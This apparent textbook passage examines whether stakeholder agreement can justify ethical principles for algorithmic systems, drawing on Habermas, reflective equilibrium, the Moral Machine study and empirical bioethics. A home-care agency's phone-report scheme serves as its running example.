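The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) proposed the discourse principle, that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. For moral norms he added a stricter test, that everyone must be able to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if the norm were generally followed.

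The vote on carers' reports fails this test even though 97% of clients supported the outcome, because the 12 clients without phones have a good reason to refuse it, however large the majority.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* lists four conditions that people must presuppose for such a discussion to make sense, but real consultations often fail to meet them.

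| Condition | How real consultations fall short |
|---|---|
| Nobody with a relevant contribution is excluded | Only about two of the ten young people who registered for a workshop on automated hiring came |
| Everyone has an equal chance to contribute | Community representatives at a British policing workshop at first needed encouragement to speak |
| People mean what they say | An employee may praise a system because her manager bought it |
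| Only the strength of reasons changes minds | Industry members of the EU's expert group reportedly threatened to leave over the word "non-negotiable" |

No real discussion fully meets these conditions, and Habermas didn't expect one to. One could therefore object that real workshops are pointless, because if what matters is what people could agree to under ideal conditions, a philosopher could work that out alone.

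Habermas (1998) replies that Kant was wrong to assume that each of us can imagine our way into everyone else's situation. When people's lives and interests differ widely, each of them has to test the norm from their own point of view, in discussion with the others. For example, a manager who imagines life without a phone may think of the inconvenience but not of the man waiting in bed.

Even a good discussion doesn't make a norm valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets consensus as a test of validity that mainly helps people identify invalid norms. A workshop can therefore give a team strong grounds for rejecting a principle when someone raises an objection that nobody can answer. If nobody objects, the team has weaker grounds for accepting it, especially if the people most likely to object weren't there.

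### Judgements that participants may have to revise

A third approach treats participants' views as a starting point. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we have little choice but to appeal to human judgement in some form, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium as a way to do this, and Norman Daniels developed it.

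The method starts with judgements people have made under good conditions, such as "It was wrong to leave him in bed until noon." People then look for principles that explain those judgements and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgement conflict, either may have to change. In the "wide" version that Rawls and Daniels preferred, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. They reach reflective equilibrium when their judgements and principles fit together.

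Clients at the agency might judge both that the man shouldn't have had to wait and that people who refuse to get a phone should accept later visits. The principle "care should depend on need" fits the first judgement but not the second. The group could make an exception to the principle or drop the second judgement. Suppose the agency then finds that most clients who "refuse" phones can't hear callers or are too confused to use a phone. The group now has a reason to drop the second judgement, because it depended on these clients having a real choice.

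Rawls wanted to start only from judgements made by people who are well informed, calm and not set to gain or lose from the outcome. But many stakeholders are invited because they stand to gain or lose, which makes their judgements about their own cases suspect. Organisers can partly avoid this problem by asking participants about cases in which they have no stake. Organisers can still rely on participants' accounts of what happens to them.

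Daniels added that, to avoid circular reasoning, the background theories that support a principle should not rest on the same judgements the principle was meant to fit. If the agency drafted its principle to match clients' complaints, it can't then cite those complaints as independent confirmation.

Reflective equilibrium was designed for one person's thinking, but others have adapted it for public decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit revised their theory of social disadvantage after discussing it with disadvantaged people and their service providers. Another proposal is to use the public's judgements about particular cases but not their theories, since many people may have no general moral theory.

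Savulescu and colleagues apply a collective version to the Moral Machine, an online study that collected over 40 million data points worldwide on whom driverless cars should save when a crash is unavoidable. Participants tended to favour young people over old, women over men and people of high social status over those of low status. In separate research by one of the three philosophers, people always chose to save non-disabled people over disabled people, even when the disability was mild.

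Majority preference doesn't settle whether a principle is right. If it did, carmakers would have a case for programming cars to sacrifice disabled pedestrians first. Savulescu and colleagues would have policymakers check preference data for effects of wording and mood, compare each preference with several serious moral theories, and discard any that most reasonable theories reject. The preference for saving women over men fails under all three theories they consider. Kantians hold that everyone has equal dignity, utilitarians count well-being, which doesn't clearly differ by sex, and contractualists ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be.

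Disability is a harder case, because some utilitarians would save non-disabled people over disabled people on the assumption that they have better lives. But in surveys many disabled people report high satisfaction with life, and most other people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if disabled. A preference shared by millions may therefore rest on a factual mistake about a minority. A German government commission on automated driving prohibited any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

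Critics object that reflective equilibrium can make prejudice coherent without making it true. A group that starts with biased judgements may choose principles to match, and two careful groups can reach different conclusions. Defenders reply that the wide version requires people to consider rival theories and evidence of bias, though they don't promise that everyone will agree. The method also gives limited guidance on what to revise when a theory conflicts with an intuition, and *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* admits that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide. A team that uses the method should therefore publish which judgements it overrode and why.

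### A right to a say

The fourth candidate is that people may have a right to help make the rules they live under, whether or not their involvement improves those rules.

Steingrüber and Baum explain how giving everyone affected a say could justify a principle politically when there is no theoretical justification for it. A proof that the principle was correct would justify imposing it, but nobody has such a proof, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and about whether there is a single right answer at all.

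The agency's vote is a counterexample, because every client had an equal say and the result was still unfair to 12 of them. Defenders can reply that the vote was legitimate even if its result was not correct. A rule is legitimate if the people who made it had the right to decide, and correct if it is the rule they should have chosen. Someone who loses a fair vote on whether the office should open on Saturdays can think the decision foolish and still accept that it binds her. But this reply fails if the 12 clients have a right to timely care, because a majority has no authority to remove that right. If the agency first guaranteed everyone a minimum of care, the vote could legitimately settle much of the rest.

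The right to a say is also stronger in some cases than in others. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for it is that rules made without people's involvement may illegitimately coerce them, but defenders then have to show that an AI system's rules coerce its users. Coercion is easier to show for a client who can't get dressed without the agency's help than for someone who can switch to another chatbot.

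Most workshops lack this kind of legitimacy, even when their conclusions are good, because they leave out most of the people affected. Public support still matters, and Savulescu and colleagues count it as a reason in favour of a policy, though stronger reasons can outweigh it.

### Do ethicists know better?

If participants' agreement can't settle what is right, a team might ask ethicists to decide. Ethicists are usually better than most people at noticing that an argument is invalid or that a principle has an unwelcome implication, but their verdicts aren't necessarily more reliable. In one study summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

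Savulescu and colleagues argue that many moral theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose lives and psychology may be unusual. Relying on these philosophers alone risks replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Policymakers can also pick the ethicist who already agrees with them.

The organisers of the Montréal Declaration argued that choices between competing values belong to all members of a democratic society, not to a minority of experts. They gave ethicists three tasks: creating good conditions for citizens to take part, clarifying the ethical issues, and explaining what is wrong with faulty arguments. Other specialists would supply facts, such as how a diagnostic algorithm learns. The organisers also had experts join the workshops as citizens, because they noted that experts tend to overrate their own opinions and can be too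 hopeful or too gloomy about technologies they know well.

They anticipated the objections that the public is too ignorant to decide and too easy for demagogues to manipulate. They answered that diverse groups with reliable information and some moderation can overcome prejudices that individuals can't. They cited Condorcet and conceded that discussion breaks his independence condition, but said that discussion within their framework "does guarantee" that participants are competent enough. This claim is too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually improves people's judgements, but it can also spread misleading evidence or lead a group to follow a bad opinion leader.

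Supporting citizens' reasoning is also harder to separate from deciding for them than the organisers suggest. An ethicist who tells a group that its argument is faulty may change the result, and in Montréal experts wrote the final text. Steingrüber and Baum mention mixed arrangements in which the public names the relevant reasons and experts then add missing ones or veto some. Only the veto gives experts the last word, since participants can still reject a reason that experts add.

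### How interview findings can enter a moral argument

Researchers in empirical bioethics combine interviews, surveys or observation with moral argument about medicine and health. They try to learn from what people do and think without "doing ethics by opinion poll", as *Mapping, framing, shaping* puts it. They haven't settled on a method. *Using symbiotic empirical ethics to explore the significance of relationships* cites a review that found 33 different methodologies in 33 publications. *The use of empirical research in bioethics* reports a survey of researchers in twelve European countries, in which most of those doing empirical work only described their findings.

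Other researchers reach a moral conclusion without stating the premise it depends on. *Empirical research in medical ethics* (Salloch, Schildmann and Vollmann, 2012) calls such studies "cryptonormative". Its example is a survey of French hospital nurses, 48% of whom supported legalising euthanasia. Nurses with training in palliative care were less likely to support legalising physician-assisted suicide, and the survey paper recommended better knowledge of palliative care, partly to clarify the debate over euthanasia. More training may well be a good idea, but recommending it on the basis of those results can suggest that lower support for legalisation would be an improvement, which the study never argues.

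European researchers have since agreed on standards for avoiding this. As *The Vagueness of Integrating the Empirical and the Normative* summarises them, a team should explain how it chose its theoretical position, justify its way of combining findings with moral argument, and report how it carried this out. Some of those who helped to write the standards doubt that facts and values come apart so neatly, according to *Standards of practice in empirical bioethics research*. A carer who says that a client was "neglected", for instance, is both describing and condemning. Numbered premises are still useful, because they show readers where a moral judgement enters. The home-care agency could write:

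1. The agency means to rank visits by need, but it learns about clients' needs from their phone reports.
2. Twelve clients have no phone, so the system ranks them below people whose needs are no greater.
3. As a result, some of them wait hours for help with getting out of bed or taking medicine.
4. Carers could file reports for these clients, at a cost of about nine seconds a day to each of the others.
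5. A care provider ought not to make some people wait longer than others with the same needs if it can prevent this at little cost to anyone else.
6. So the agency ought to prevent these delays, by having carers file reports or in some other way that works as well.

This argument doesn't rely on agreement among stakeholders. The first four premises are factual, and the agency can check them against its records, visit logs and interviews. The fifth is moral. To reject the conclusion, a critic has to dispute one of the five premises, and it isn't enough to point out that 388 clients voted the other way.

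Interviews can properly affect the argument by supplying facts about consequences, as in the third premise. If a client says that a late visit made her miss her insulin, the delays are more serious than the agency thought. The majority's vote may also be a clue to a missing fact. If the 388 clients expected to lose ten minutes a day, the agency should find out whether they know something about carers' schedules that the agency doesn't.

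Interviews can test the moral premise by raising a case that nobody considered when writing it. Suppose a carer describes two clients with the same needs, one of whom asked for a later visit so she could sleep in. The fifth premise, read literally, would require the agency to wake her. The agency should limit the premise to people who haven't chosen to wait.

Interviews can also reveal an overlooked reason. One of the 12 clients might say that she would rather wait than have a carer report on how she lives. The fifth premise covers the burden on everyone else but not on the person the agency is trying to help. Even if she is the only one of 400 clients who feels this way, her reason is good enough to change the premise. The agency should ask each client before a carer files a report, and offer anyone who says no another way to report.
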